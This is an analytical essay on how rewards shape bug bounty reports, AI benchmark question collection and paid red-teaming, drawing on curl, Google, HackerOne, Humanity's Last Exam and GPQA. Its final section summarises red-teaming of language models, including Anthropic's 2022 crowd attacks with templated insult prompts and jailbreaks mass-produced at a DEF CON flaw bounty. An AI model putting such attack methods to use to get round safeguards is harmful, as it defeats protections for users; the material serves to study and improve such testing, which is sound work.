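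Confirmed vulnerabilities usually receive a CVE, an entry in an international catalogue, which can itself be a reward because researchers can cite it as proof of their work. In December 2025 curl fixed a bug that an attacker could exploit only if a user connected to an address with an invalid name and several other unlikely conditions held. The team refused to issue a CVE. In February, after the bounty had closed, the reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees such disputes, and MITRE sided with curl in June. Stenberg declined to guess why the CVE mattered so much to the reporter. The reporter may have hoped to be paid, since the original report was made while the bounty was open.

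### Minor flaws in public

By October the team was again getting more reports than it could comfortably handle. Since 26 October 2026 curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws as public issues on GitHub. Only high and critical ones still go through HackerOne, where the details stay private until a fix is ready. A reporter who is unsure of the severity can use HackerOne, but if the team rates the flaw low or medium, it closes the report and asks for a new one on GitHub, so exaggerating the severity makes a little extra work for the reporter.

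On GitHub, a maintainer labels the report for assessment, and anyone can comment on whether the problem is real and how serious it is. The team then rates it as a medium vulnerability, a low one or not a vulnerability, and will reconsider if someone makes a good argument. Stenberg hoped that outsiders would help with triage, check the fixes and write some of the public advisories. He expected more people to share the work on each report, but didn't expect the amount of work to shrink.

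The disadvantage is that attackers can also read about a flaw before users have a fixed version. Stenberg accepted this for minor flaws because they do limited damage. Over 90% of submissions in recent years had quickly turned out to be below high severity. The risk is also somewhat lower because researchers tend to overstate severity, so they are unlikely to mistake a grave flaw for a minor one and post it in public.

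The team considered dismissing low-severity flaws altogether, but if it refuses a CVE for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else may issue one. If it stopped reading AI-assisted reports, it could also miss serious flaws. In September Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's scanner to find a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading data to it. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

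The scanner's November batch contained nothing comparable. Stenberg split it into separate GitHub issues and submitted them over several days so the team wouldn't receive them all at once. When he wrote about the results, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and he was thinking of leaving the programme if later batches were as trivial.

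## What rewards do across bug bounty programmes

On 1 October 2026, eight months after curl stopped paying for reports, Google closed part of one of its own bounty programmes for much the same reason. Its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, which opened in August 2022, pays people who find flaws in the free software Google releases, such as the programming language Go. The programme no longer accepts new reports of product vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the code itself that put users' data at risk. Google blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

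Google kept the rest of the programme open and still takes supply-chain reports, which describe ways to slip malicious code into the software before users download it. The pause doesn't affect reports sent before October (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google pointed researchers to its other bounties and to a scheme that pays for security improvements instead of reports, and promised an update in early 2027.

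The pause covers product vulnerabilities, which earn less than supply-chain compromises. In March 2025 Google offered $500 to $7,500 for a product vulnerability in its most important projects, and $3,133.70 to $31,337 for a supply-chain compromise. If both kinds of report take equally long to check, supply-chain reports are worth reading even when a smaller share of them are real. Google didn't give this as its reason, though, and supply-chain reports may have attracted less AI slop.

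In March 2026 Google had already begun to require stronger proof for some reports, because many AI-written ones contained made-up ways to trigger a flaw or described bugs that hardly mattered, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). The requirement made honest reports more work to write, but evidently didn't keep out enough of the bad ones.

### More reports, with the same share valid

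Google doesn't seem to have published how many reports it received or rejected, but HackerOne has released figures for its whole platform. It received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and the valid share held steady at roughly 25%, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* by its co-founder Rice (2026). Valid and invalid reports therefore both rose by roughly 76%.

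| | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | about 26,700 | 46,947 |
| Valid | about 6,700 | about 11,700 |
| Not valid | about 20,000 | about 35,200 |

More reports do not necessarily mean worse ones. Companies received about 5,000 more valid reports in the month, and 32% of valid reports were high or critical severity, up from the usual 26 to 28%. But someone also had to reject 15,000 more invalid reports. An invalid share of three in four is arguably a "vast majority" too, so Google's programme may not have been unusual.

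HackerOne has a commercial interest in these numbers. In April it used them to launch a paid service that checks reports (HackerOne, 2026), and customers have more reason to buy that service if they receive many genuine findings. Neither Rice nor the launch announcement explains how HackerOne counts duplicates, so it is hard to compare today's figure with the *invalid* share of around 25% that HackerOne reported a decade ago (cited in Laszka and colleagues).

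A steady average can also hide programmes that are doing badly. Lee reports in *Navigating the AI Wave*, another HackerOne account, that the surge hit public programmes harder than private ones, and programmes covering open-source code harder still. The software company Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and a smaller share of them were worthwhile, according to its *Agents vs. agents* (2026). An engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, so reading them all would take 700 to 1,400 hours, roughly one person working full time for those six months.

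Elastic now uses an AI system for the first review of each report, at about $2 a report. Its decisions matched those of Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes. It rejects roughly 70% of the reports it reviews, even after HackerOne's own AI filter has removed some bad ones. A person still makes every final decision. Cheap triage makes it worthwhile to accept more doubtful reports, but only if the cost of that human check doesn't cancel out the savings.

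### How many more findings a higher reward buys

Economists measure the response to pay as an elasticity, the percentage change in supply divided by the percentage change in price. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated it from HackerOne's records for August 2014 to January 2020, which covered over 50,000 valid reports. They related the number of valid reports each programme received in a month to its average bounty and to other things that might matter, such as the programme's age and the company's revenue. In their main estimate, the part due to pay was

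0.79 · ln(average bounty)

The median programme received four valid reports a month, so its elasticity is 0.79 / 4, or about 0.2. Doubling the bounty adds 0.79 × ln 2, or roughly half a report a month. Comparing each programme only with itself over time gave a slightly lower figure.

Sridhar and Ng conclude that hackers care mostly about things other than money, such as experience and reputation. They also think their elasticity estimate is probably too low, because they couldn't account for the severity of flaws. A month with one report of a severe flaw combines a high average bounty with few reports, which makes good pay look ineffective. Ng worked at HackerOne, and a low elasticity suited the company because it suggests that customers with small budgets can still benefit.

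Google's July 2024 reward increase is more informative about severity. The top reward for flaws in the most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same. Wang and colleagues examined 957 distinct vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and December 2024. The monthly total rose by about 13, or 37%, but they couldn't show that the reward was responsible. They estimated an immediate increase of 10 a month, with a margin of error from a drop of 8 to a rise of 28.

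The evidence is stronger for the most valuable findings. Reports of flaws in the most sensitive systems rose by an estimated 2.3 a month, a statistically significant increase. Two Google programmes that kept their old rewards showed no significant increase in any type of bug. Wang and colleagues also looked at bugs of high or critical severity and at "high merit" bugs, whose reports Google's reviewers had marked as exceptionally good.

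| | Bugs per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 and 15.3 | $2,292 and $7,558 | 0.24 |
| High merit | 1.5 and 4.7 | $5,064 and $13,017 | 1.34 |

The first elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's. The second is much higher, but it is estimated from a few bugs a month, and its margin of error runs from 0.36 to 5.39.

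Each extra finding costs more than the average reward, because the company also pays the higher rate for bugs it would have received anyway. Google's monthly spending on bugs of high or critical severity rose from about $22,600 to $115,900. If the higher reward caused the whole increase of 5.45 bugs a month, each additional bug cost about $17,000. That may still be worth paying for a flaw that could expose millions of accounts.

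Wang and colleagues counted only valid bugs and removed duplicates, so their figures can't show whether the higher rewards also attracted more false reports.

### Who responds to the money

After Google raised its rewards, about as many new researchers submitted a first report each month as before, but a small group of them found far more bugs than earlier newcomers had. People who had already taken part also found a larger share of the most valuable bugs, and a middle tier made up a smaller share of all findings. Some of the gain therefore came from researchers redirecting their effort, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, though in this case Google wanted that shift.

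Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of participant. Most people report a flaw they came across while using a product, and need only enough money to justify writing it up. Professionals choose which programmes to work on, so they respond to higher rewards. HackerOne's managers gave Sridhar and Ng a similar account, saying that the size of the reward matters to the best hackers but hardly to beginners, who want exposure. This could explain why Sridhar and Ng found such a weak response to rewards across ordinary programmes. It also means that Google may have drawn some of its new talent from other companies' programmes, in which case the total supply of findings grew by less than Google's did.

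Higher pay can't explain the surge of 2026. The average bounty on HackerOne rose by 4% in the year covered by HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*, and the number of valid reports rose by 7%. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 4% rise in pay would produce less than 1% more valid reports, far below the increase of about 76% by March 2026. The surge is much more likely to have happened because flaws became easier to find and write up.

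In 2026 Google cut rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser and raised them for Android, where it now favours types of flaw that AI tools have trouble finding, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. It also wants reports with concrete proof and, ideally, a suggested fix, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

### Why reporters leave the checking to the programme

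The hacker in Laszka and colleagues' model earns nothing from checking, and so does none. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a hacker has 40 hours a month. Each hour of searching turns up one possible flaw, and a quarter of these flaws are real. Checking a possible flaw takes 15 minutes and shows for certain whether it is real. A valid report earns $500.

Consider a researcher who is paid $500 for each valid report. If she checks nothing, she submits 40 reports, 10 of them valid, and earns $5,000. If she checks everything, she has time to find only 32 possible flaws, submits the 8 real ones, and earns $4,000. Checking costs her $1,000 but leaves the company's triage team with 32 fewer reports to read.

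Programmes can change this calculation in several ways.

| Rule | Share she checks | Reports | Valid | She earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 40 | 10 | $5,000 |
| At least half her reports must be valid | 67% | 17 | 8.6 | $4,290 |
| At most 10 reports a month | 92% | 10 | 8.1 | $4,060 |
| $125 extra per valid report if none are invalid | 100% | 8 | 8 | $5,000 |

The limit of 10 reports works well here because it makes each submission too valuable to use on a guess. But the right limit depends on the person. With a limit of four, she would find and check four real flaws in 20 hours and then stop, so the company would miss half of the flaws she could have found. A fixed accuracy requirement has a similar weakness. It barely affects someone who looks for obvious flaws, but it may drive away a specialist who needs days to confirm each suspicion.

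The accuracy bonus leaves her exactly as well off as before, so a slightly larger one would make her better off for working carefully. The current bonus costs the company $1,000 a month. The company could spend the same amount by paying her about $31 for each of the 32 checks, but then she could claim checks she never made. With the bonus, the company has to judge only the reports.

Suppose triage costs $100 per report. If a researcher checks her findings first and submits 8 reports instead of 40, the company saves $3,200 and pays a $1,000 bonus. It also receives two fewer valid findings, because she spent that time checking. On these numbers, the company comes out ahead only if a valid finding is worth less than $1,600 to it. For more serious flaws, it does better to accept the raw reports and sort them itself. This is one reason for a company to set different rules for minor and serious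 findings.

Checking AI findings before reporting them can greatly reduce their number. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, at most about 5% of the original findings (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). The rest weren't necessarily false, since some may have been duplicates or real but trivial bugs.

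Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that outsiders can't help much with triage unless the team already trusts them, because the team has to repeat a stranger's checks. He adds that maintainers can now run the same AI tools themselves, and that an inbox of outside reports is about as noisy as the tools' raw output. If he is right, companies gain very little by paying bounties for flaws that those tools find easily.

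### Track records and submission limits

Platforms try to make up for the lack of trust with reputation scores. HackerOne's Signal score is the average number of points a person has earned per report. Node.js, an open-source system for running JavaScript programs, now requires a Signal of at least 1.0. Its security team had received over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, more than it could handle. Newcomers without a score can still submit a limited number of reports.

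What such a requirement demands depends on how the platform awards points. Suppose a valid report earns 7 points and one closed as "not applicable" loses 5. If p is the share of valid reports, the average reaches 1.0 when

7p − 5(1 − p) ≥ 1

which means that at least half must be valid. If the team instead closes failed reports as "informative", at no cost in points, one valid report in seven is enough. The label can therefore matter more than the threshold, which helps explain why some of curl's reporters argued over it.

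The requirement blocks people who have sent many bad reports from one account. It does less to stop someone who opens a new account, because any allowance for honest beginners also applies to them. Lee explains that HackerOne uses past data to distinguish trusted researchers from new accounts that rely only on automated tools, and that it routes reports to analysts partly based on the sender's record. This is gentler than a ban because reports from unknown senders are still read.

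These rules can penalise honest newcomers for bad luck. Someone whose reports are valid 60% of the time, far above HackerOne's average, would have a long-run score of 2.2 on the points above, comfortably over the limit. But after only three reports, there is a 35% chance that at least two have failed, which leaves the score below 1.0. A beginner in that position may never get to show how good their later reports would have been. The rule also gives everyone with a score near the limit a reason to hold back a doubtful report of something serious and send a safe report of something minor.

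These losses could be large if talent is concentrated. According to a figure Sridhar and Ng cite, the top 7% of hackers submit nearly 40% of valid reports. Most of Google's productive newcomers in 2024 had no record in its other programmes. These newcomers may have had excellent records elsewhere, but a score earned on one platform doesn't necessarily count on another. Nobody seems to have measured how many real flaws go unreported because of a reputation requirement.

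Private programmes admit only people the company has invited. Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes engage 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports, so each participant sends roughly three times as many invalid reports. This is consistent with invitations changing who takes part, though the companies and participants differ in other ways too. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026. Such a split lets strangers submit reports while the company deals separately with people it knows.

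### The race to report first

When two people find the same flaw, bounty programmes usually pay only the first to report it. This stops a group of friends from selling one finding several times, and it encourages people to report a dangerous flaw quickly. But people who take time to check a finding risk losing the payment to someone who reports it sooner.

Suppose a possible flaw has a 25% chance of being real, the bounty is $500, and a rejection does $50 worth of damage to the reporter's reputation. Reporting it at once is worth

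0.25 × $500 − 0.75 × $50 = $87.50

If she spends a day checking first, she no longer risks a rejection. But with probability q somebody else reports the flaw that day, so waiting is worth $125 × (1 − q), leaving aside the value of her time. Once q exceeds 30%, she is better off reporting without checking. If q were 50%, the damage from a rejection would have to exceed $83 for checking to make sense. A penalty that works in a quiet programme can therefore be too small when more people are competing to report the same flaws.

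AI tools have probably made such races more common. Lee attributes the many duplicates in open-source programmes partly to researchers running similar scanners over the same code. Slow repairs add to the duplicates, because others can keep finding a flaw until somebody fixes it. According to Rice, companies fixed about 19% more vulnerabilities than a year earlier, while submissions grew by 76%.

Duplicates also take time to recognise, even when they are accurate. Sophos, a security company that runs its own bounty programme, lists duplicates among the reports it has to filter out, and says the ratio of valid to invalid reports was already fairly low before AI lowered it further.

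Faster repairs should reduce duplicate reports and make hunting more attractive, since fewer people would spend time on flaws that others had already reported. Sridhar and Ng found no clear relationship between how quickly a programme fixed flaws and how many valid reports it received. However, their data end in January 2020, before researchers could all use similar AI tools on the same code.

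## Exam questions bought because AI models fail them

A report that an AI model answered a question wrongly is often harder to check than a report of a software flaw, because somebody has to know the right answer. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Leading models already scored over 90% on popular older tests, so the organisers wanted questions that those models couldn't answer. Each question they accepted was in effect a finding of something the models got wrong.

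*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees.

The organisers chose the winners by quality rather than paying for each failure, but a question could compete only if the models failed it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version the organisers published in *Nature*, describes how contributors submitted each question with an answer and an explanation, and the organisers' system tried it on four to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the question asked for an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong.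 If it was multiple-choice, one model could get it right, in case it had guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers and organisers narrowed these down to 6,000 candidates, and then to the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. They checked whether each question followed the guidelines, which asked for precise questions with a single clear answer that nobody could simply look up. They didn't have to confirm that the answer was right. Their instructions let them skip fully verifying a contributor's explanation if this would take more than five minutes, and checking a question that every leading model gets wrong will often take longer than that.

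A contributor therefore had little financial reason to double-check an answer, much like the hacker in Laszka and colleagues' model. About one in 24 of the questions that the models failed won a prize, and the prize money averaged $38 across all of those questions. But contributors had reputations to protect, because the organisers recorded their names and institutions.

### Why wrong answers get through

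A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong. Selecting questions only by whether models fail them does not separate the two cases.

Suppose contributors submit 100 questions, and 5 of them have a wrong answer key. The models correctly answer 80% of the 95 sound questions, so the organisers reject 76 of these and keep 19. The models never match a wrong key, so all 5 flawed questions pass. Of the 24 questions left, 5 are flawed, so the error rate has risen from 5% to about 21%, although no contributor was dishonest or unusually careless.

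In general, the share of surviving questions that are wrong is

e / (e + (1 − e)·(1 − a))

where e is the share of submitted questions with a wrong key and a is the share of sound questions that the models answer correctly. With e at 5%, the result depends heavily on how good the models are.

| Sound questions the models answer correctly | Surviving questions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
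| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

The same rate of honest mistakes therefore does more damage as models improve. Testing each question on more models has a similar effect. If three models each answer 40% of the sound questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will be right on 78% of those questions. Requiring all three models to fail, rather than just one, makes the exam much harder but also increases its share of wrong answers.

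Contributors could also revise a question and try again. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change something, such as the number of answer choices. A change can make the models fail because the question is now harder, or because it has accidentally become ambiguous. In the second case, the contributor might still take the failure as a sign that the question had improved.

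In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence that the questions models fail are more often flawed. They ran AI models on 380 multiple-choice questions about bioengineering, then picked the 20 that models most often got right and the 20 they most often got wrong. Experts had already reviewed these 40 questions once. Experts from other research groups then reviewed them again without knowing which were which, and flagged 5 of the 20 easiest and 16 of the 20 hardest for revision or removal.

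A flagged question doesn't necessarily have a wrong answer key, and the 20 hardest questions are an extreme sample. But the best models answered up to 90% of the remaining questions correctly, so Ye and colleagues clearly hadn't required contributors to write questions that the models would fail. Flawed questions collected among the ones models got wrong even though contributors weren't rewarded for making models fail.

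The same thing happens when programs write the test items. For *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), researchers used eight automated methods to alter sentences from film reviews so that a model would misjudge whether they were positive or negative. The attacks succeeded 63% of the time on average. The researchers kept an altered sentence only if at least four people agreed on its meaning and that meaning still matched the original label. On average, 86% of the altered sentences failed these checks, and the success rate fell to about 6%. Most of the model's apparent failures came from sentences that the attack had made unclear or given a different meaning.

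### How many of the exam's answers are wrong

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, tested its agent on the exam and noticed answers that looked wrong. In July 2025 it published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Its agent searched for published evidence, and a team of chemists and biologists judged the answers and the contributors' explanations. FutureHouse concluded that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research.

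One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key listed oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have only ever made five atoms, so a model that named a naturally occurring gas would be marked wrong. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

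FutureHouse blamed the incentive, because contributors had to write questions that models got wrong, while reviewers didn't have to make sure the answers were right. It argued that this produced trick questions that confused even the people who wrote and reviewed them. The selection effect makes this explanation plausible, but the audit couldn't test it, because that would have required comparing the error rate among accepted questions with the rate among those the models answered correctly, which never entered the exam.

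FutureHouse also had a stake in the result, since its agent's wrong answers look better if the exam is at fault. And an agent that searches published papers can't settle a question about unpublished work.

Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response. In their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. If one expert's objection is enough to count against an answer, the figure rises to 25%, just below the bottom of FutureHouse's range. The two sides' estimates are therefore closer than 18% and 29% suggest, and part of the dispute is about what should count as a wrong answer.

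The organisers gave three reasons for not relying on a single expert.

- One reviewer sometimes knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.
- Some answers came from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up.
- Some multiple-choice questions asked only for the most plausible of the options, while outside reviewers looked for proof that the answer was right.

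The first is a good reason to use several reviewers and let the author reply. The second is more of a problem for the exam, because if only the author can check an answer, nobody else can tell whether a model that disagrees with it is wrong.

The organisers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public exam as a whole. They had hired students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions. When a student reported an error, the students, organisers and original authors discussed it until they agreed. After the first sample, the organisers looked for similar problems elsewhere in the exam, including among questions from authors with low acceptance rates, then drew a second sample.

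A small share of wrong answer keys among the submissions could explain the lower error estimates. If the models failed every question with a wrong key, and later reviews left the proportion of wrong keys unchanged, then wrong keys in only about 3% of the original 70,000 attempts would produce an 18% error rate. This calculation is rough because many attempts were probably new versions of the same question.

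### Corrected versions

After releasing the exam, the organisers opened what they called a bug bounty for errors and checked each report by hand. They also removed questions that models could answer with a simple web search, and promised a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions it had vetted, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

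The most thorough correction came from the Chinese company Alibaba. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked outside experts to check the question, answer and explanation of every item, and had several AI models attempt each question eight times. The company's own experts then decided which items to accept. Two independent teams proposed corrections for items that looked repairable. Of the questions, 668 needed no change, 1,143 were usable after revision, and 689 remained uncertain.

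Some revisions corrected only the explanation or the formatting, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. The models' scores allow a better estimate. On text-only questions, GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 percentage points where the question or answer had been revised, and by 10 points overall, so those revised questions must make up about 26% of the text-only exam. The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%. These estimates still include questions with the right answer but faulty wording, and leave out any errors among the uncertain questions.

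| Model | Whole exam, before and after | Revised questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% and 48% | 19% and 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% and 47% | 20% and 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% and 43% | 14% and 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% and 36% | 8% and 47% |

The corrections raised the scores of all seven models in the comparison but didn't change their order. The flaws had therefore made the models look less knowledgeable and more overconfident than they were. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions.

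The scores from before the corrections show that models sometimes match a flawed question's key, although the worked example assumes they never do. This changes the result only slightly. If the models matched 15% of the wrong keys, 18% of the surviving questions would be wrong instead of 21%.

All seven models scored higher on the revised questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. The selection effect predicts this, because a flawed question can pass the filter without being hard. However, Zhai and colleagues also used AI models to identify suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but they may have favoured answers that models tend to give. Alibaba also develops Qwen, one of the models in the comparison.

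### Paying for agreement as well as difficulty

Rein and colleagues paid for difficult questions differently when they built *GPQA* (2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Question writers earned more when other experts in the field chose the same answer, and also when skilled people from other fields got the question wrong. Rewarding only the non-experts' mistakes would have the same weakness as rewarding models' mistakes, because when the answer key is wrong, even correct answers are marked as mistakes. With the reward for expert agreement, a wrong key would usually cost its writer money.

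Experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that the experts later recognised. Non-experts scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing would have scored 25%.

Experts make mistakes on hard questions, so the 74% doesn't mean that the other 26% of the keys were wrong. It also doesn't show how much the pay scheme helped, because Rein and colleagues had no comparison group of writers paid only for difficulty.

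The worked example left 19 sound questions and 5 with wrong answer keys. Suppose an independent expert correctly answers 70% of the sound questions and happens to match 10% of the wrong keys. If the organisers keep only the questions on which the expert agrees with the key, they will have, on average, about 13 sound questions and 0.5 with wrong keys. The error rate falls from 21% to under 4%, but they lose 30% of the sound questions, probably including many of the hardest.

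This is a serious problem for an exam at the edge of human knowledge, because few people can answer its questions independently. Rein and colleagues' strictest subset, which selects for questions that experts agree on and non-experts get wrong, contains only 198 of the 448 questions. Rewarding agreement also gives writers a reason to avoid topics on which experts disagree.

Some researchers still pay only for faults. For *LabCompiler* (2026), experts earned $10 for each laboratory protocol they selected for a test of AI models. The protocols came from iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, and each qualified only if it had a clear defect and a scientifically defensible correction, so experts earned nothing for reading a sound one.

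Requiring a correction probably discouraged far-fetched claims. The experts were also established scientists, judging by their citation counts, so $10 may not have tempted them much. But the paper's audit covered a different set of protocols, to which the researchers had deliberately added errors, so it doesn't show how many of the paid-for defects were real.

### Training on questions that fool a model

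Developers have also trained models on questions that models fail, hoping they will learn to rely less on superficial patterns. Kaushik and colleagues tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They randomly assigned people to write reading-comprehension questions either in the ordinary way or while trying to fool a model that answered each question as they wrote it. The researchers then trained models on each kind of question.

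Models trained on questions written to fool a model usually did better on other such questions, but they did worse on a varied collection of tests from other sources. People who search for one model's weaknesses may write many questions about those weaknesses and few about everything else, so a model trained on their questions learns from an unusual sample.

A later study, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2022), had a more encouraging result. Wallace and colleagues had people write examples over 20 rounds and updated the model between rounds, so writers had to keep finding new weaknesses. The model had to decide whether a statement followed from a passage. Models trained on these examples made 26% fewer errors on a test prepared by experts than models trained on ordinary examples. Repeated updates may prevent writers from reusing the same trick. But the study used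 only a small set of passages, so it doesn't contradict Kaushik and colleagues' finding that the benefits may not carry over to other material.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) argues against measuring how reliable models are by searching for simple questions they fail. Questions found this way generally don't resemble the unusual cases that come up in real use. A low score on them shows that the model has weaknesses, but not how often an ordinary user would run into one. The paper makes an exception for users who deliberately look for failures, such as people trying to make a chatbot misbehave.

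## Paying people to make AI models misbehave

Red-teamers might try to get a model to insult people, leak private records or explain how to make a weapon. In one early project, Anthropic paid most of its red-teamers by the task, so they earned the same whether or not the model misbehaved. Contests and bounties now pay for successful attacks, so somebody has to decide what counts as a success.

### Anthropic's crowd of 2022

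*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States to attack its models between November 2021 and June 2022. Those models are long out of date, but the paper gives a detailed account of the pay and the judging.

Of the workers, 307 came from Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The other 17 came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and earned $20 an hour. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it say harmful things. At each turn the assistant produced two answers, and the worker chose the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

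Pay didn't depend on the rating or the assistant's behaviour, so workers had no financial reason to exaggerate their success. But those on Mechanical Turk could earn more per hour by hurrying. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that people could finish at least two sets an hour, or one conversation every six minutes, which would earn them $15 an hour at the lowest rate. Someone who needed only three minutes per conversation would have earned $30 an hour.

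Some workers saved time by writing a template that asked for an insult and sending it repeatedly with different words in its two blanks. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the way Mechanical Turk pays, since workers there earn more by completing more tasks. That is plausible, but they don't report how many attacks came from templates, or whether the workers paid by the hour used them less.

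The two pay groups could have provided a rough test, but Ganguli and colleagues used the platform only as a control variable, to check that their comparison of models still held. They published the attacks with a platform label and an anonymous number for each worker, so other researchers could count the repeats in each group. However, 17 people is a small group, and workers were not randomly assigned to a pay scheme.

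About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, or over 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. When so few people supply most of the data, attacks that rely on one person's shortcut can make up a noticeable part of it. Anthropic's staff found successful kinds of attack that don't appear in the dataset, and no worker tried to get the models to write harmful code. Pay may not explain the lack of coding attacks, since the instructions didn't mention code and few of the workers may have been programmers.

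### How far reviewers agreed with the attackers

Workers called about 35% of their attacks successful. To check such ratings, Anthropic had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is how often two raters agree, and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa for the attacker and the three reviewers together was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. For the reviewers alone, kappa on success or failure was 0.55.

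If raters call 35% of conversations successful, two of them will agree by chance 54.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.55 then means that two reviewers agreed on about 80% of conversations. By the same arithmetic, an attacker and a reviewer agreed on about 74%, so attackers disagreed with reviewers only a little more often than reviewers disagreed with each other. Ganguli and colleagues don't report whether attackers tended to rate themselves too highly.

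If Anthropic had paid for each success and let one reviewer decide, many doubtful attacks would have earned money and some good ones would have earned nothing, because reviewers disagreed about one conversation in five. The threshold formula implies that when a checker often passes false reports, people have a reason to submit almost anything.

The reviewers earned at least $20 an hour. Content-moderation professionals had advised Anthropic to pay for time instead of setting quotas, because quotas add to the stress of reading harmful material. Anthropic followed this advice for the reviewers but not for most of the attackers.

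### Flaws in a model's documentation

In August 2024, at the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas, 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports.

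The panel wanted more than one harmful answer, because language models give varying answers and sometimes fail, so a single failure may be nothing new. To count as a flaw, a model's behaviour had to contradict its documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims that no model could meet. The panel also asked whether the problem was important and whether the evidence supported it.

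Suppose the documentation states that a filter blocks 95% of a certain kind of harmful request. A participant tries 20 such requests, and 5 get through. If the claim were true, a result that bad would happen by luck only about once in 400 tests, so it would be good evidence against the claim. But if she had tried 200 requests, about 10 would have got through even if the claim were true, and she could have reported 5 of those with 15 that the filter blocked.

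The organisers guarded against this by recording every request and answer. Spot checks found several reports whose claims didn't match their own data. But a recorded result could still be due to luck. If all 495 participants had run the 20-request test on a filter that worked as described, one would probably have got the damning result by chance. A company can deal with this by repeating the test on new requests before it pays.

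The panel sent most reports back at the first check, usually because they gave only one example of a known type of failure. To keep people motivated, it added a $50 award on the first day for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. McGregor and colleagues write that the small award "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that people could mass-produce. At the end of that day, the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks but kept the award for other single examples.

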